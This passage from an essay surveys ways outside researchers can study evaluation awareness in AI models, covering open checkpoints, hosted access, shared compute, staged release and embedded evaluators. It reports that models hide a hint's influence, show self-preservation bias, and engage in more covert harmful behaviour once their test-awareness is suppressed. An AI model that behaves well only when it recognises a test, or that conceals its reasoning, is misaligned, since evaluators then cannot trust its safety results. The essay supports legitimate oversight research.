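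An outsider can go further and repeat part of the training. The group cbai-eval-awareness reran the first 100 steps of fine-tuning, with Ai2's data in the original order, to make the checkpoints in *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, because Ai2 hadn't published any that close together. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* uses four of Ai2's checkpoints to study when a model starts to hide the influence of a hint. Outside researchers can't study this in gpt-oss without its base model.

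Even this record is incomplete, because Ai2 released the data for reinforcement learning but not the responses the model generated while training on it. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore couldn't examine the last stage the way they examined the first two.

Olmo's mentions of testing may have little effect on its safety scores. In the study by Goodfire and the AI Security Institute, 3 to 6% of responses mentioned testing, and refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among them. Even if the mentions caused all the extra refusals, they would add at most about one percentage point to the overall refusal rate (6% of 18). Bharadwaj and Kirk also warn that Olmo was trained quite differently from current frontier models.

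Olmo is free to download, and researchers don't need approval for their projects. Running the 32-billion-parameter model takes a data-centre chip, and retraining it takes far more computing power. Ai2 made smaller experiments easier on 30 November 2026 by releasing Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share a design and training recipe. It comes with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training, so a researcher can start from a checkpoint, change the recipe and see the effect. Ai2 presents it as an updated version of Pythia, which dates from 2023.

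Olmicro should be very good for studying how abilities develop, but probably not for studying evaluation awareness. Models this small are unlikely to have much evaluation awareness, since even the much larger Olmo 3 rarely mentions tests.

### Capability: Kimi K3

A researcher who needs a stronger model can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. CBS News reports that, according to Moonshot, K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but matches or beats some closed models in some areas, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

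The model's size is a serious obstacle. Moonshot publishes the weights in the same 4-bit format that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. At 4.25 bits each, the 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes, so just holding the model would take at least 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Activations and any parameters stored at higher precision would need more memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the model would need 70 GPUs. Few academic groups have that many to spare for one experiment.

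Outside teams have already been unable to run some experiments on models smaller than this one. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias* reports that steering wasn't feasible for Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1. Claude's weights are private, but DeepSeek-R1's are public, so its 671 billion parameters were probably the problem. Goodfire's team studied DeepSeek-R1's activations for its work on performative reasoning, so well-equipped companies can evidently do research with public weights that many other researchers can't.

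It's much easier to test Kimi K3 through a hosting company. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested it for evaluation awareness, honesty, refusals and dangerous knowledge without running the model himself. He compared Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and a filter, to the official weights hosted by another company, with reasoning off and no filter. Another company could host the model only because its weights are open. But because the two services differed in several ways, we can't tell whether the filter or the reasoning caused any difference in the results.

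Model hosts usually return text but not activations. Some also return logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri proposes using logits to detect when a model is aware of being evaluated but doesn't say so. This could be a cheap compromise for models too big to run locally, although researchers couldn't use it to suppress the awareness.

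Kimi K3's licence shouldn't hinder researchers, because neither of the conditions Lambert reports affects an academic paper. Large companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement, and products with very large audiences or revenues must display the model's name.

Ready-made interpretability tools are harder to find. Alibaba has released a suite for some of its Qwen models, but it wouldn't work on Kimi K3. Researchers who want sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for a model as large as Kimi K3 will probably have to train their own, even though they can barely run the model.

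### Hardware: shared research computing

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project based at Northeastern University, is meant to help with this problem by keeping large open-weight models running on shared hardware. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, sends it over the internet, and gets the results back. Unlike an ordinary API, the service lets researchers steer a model or train a probe on it, and they don't need to own the GPUs.

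Heidari and colleagues' experiments would suit a service like this because they mostly involve running a model many times with small edits. Long jobs, such as training a cross-layer transcoder, would suit it less well. Researchers are also limited to the models the service hosts, and they share those models with other users.

Shared hardware doesn't give outside researchers access to private weights. They could rerun the Nemotron experiment on a much larger open-weight model to test whether suppression starts to matter as awareness increases, but only Anthropic could find that out for Claude.

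### Supervised access: staged release

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a way to give some researchers access to a model's internals before its developer decides whether to publish the model. The company has released the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. For future models that might be more dangerous, it proposes widening access in steps as evidence of their safety accumulates, much as Casper and colleagues had recommended.

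A company might first offer a model to a limited group through an API. Vetted defenders could fine-tune it to build protections, and vetted safety researchers could get white-box access. The public would have monitored access before the company decided whether to release the weights. It could decide not to, so researchers might get to study a model whose weights are never released.

Thinking Machines already sells hosted fine-tuning through Tinker. Users can write their own training loops, while the company watches for misuse and can withdraw access. An outside group could use Tinker to train a model organism that behaves differently when it recognises a test, but would still need access to the model's activations to suppress that recognition. The company plans grants for safety research on Tinker, which would help with the cost.

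Thinking Machines says it will publish its access criteria later and hasn't settled what evidence would justify moving from one step of the plan to the next. For researchers, the most important missing term is whether they could publish without the company's approval. If a researcher found that a model behaves worse once its evaluation awareness is removed, that would be a reason to delay the release. If publication required approval, the company could keep that finding from everyone else.

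The company acknowledges that Inkling isn't a frontier model, and anyone can already download it. The proposal would matter far more if a developer applied it to a model like Claude Mythos.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a lab. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay calling for the industry to control the pace of AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedding is the only form of access that could give outsiders everything Anthropic's own researchers had, including private weights, training environments and usage logs.

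Letting outsiders look inside a model would go well beyond the special access that already exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that vetted people and organisations can use that model directly, with fewer safeguards in biology and cybersecurity than the public version. This access lets them test what the model will do, but not examine its internals.

Prompts alone may not be enough to test a model that recognises tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. With access to the activations, the evaluator could have suppressed this awareness and run the tests again, as Anthropic does. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for several labs,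 describes experiments in which removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common. An embedded evaluator who can't suppress this awareness might write a reassuring report about a model that behaved well only because it was being tested.

Evaluators with special access have been able to publish findings that a lab might not like. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate undercuts Anthropic's own, more cautious assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR had tested an early version of a related model that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so ordinary customers couldn't have repeated the work.

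The drawback is that very few people can take part. The developer has to let an evaluator in, and a student with a good idea has no obvious way to apply. Evaluators also need funding, and an organisation that depended on the lab for it would have a reason to be lenient.

Some limits on what evaluators can publish are hard to avoid. Anthropic removed parts of its own Risk Report to protect intellectual property, and it would presumably expect evaluators to leave out similar details. A reasonable agreement would let the company remove trade secrets and dangerous information but not change or delay the evaluator's conclusions. Without that protection, an embedded evaluator would have less freedom to report findings than an outside researcher using Olmo, despite having more to study.
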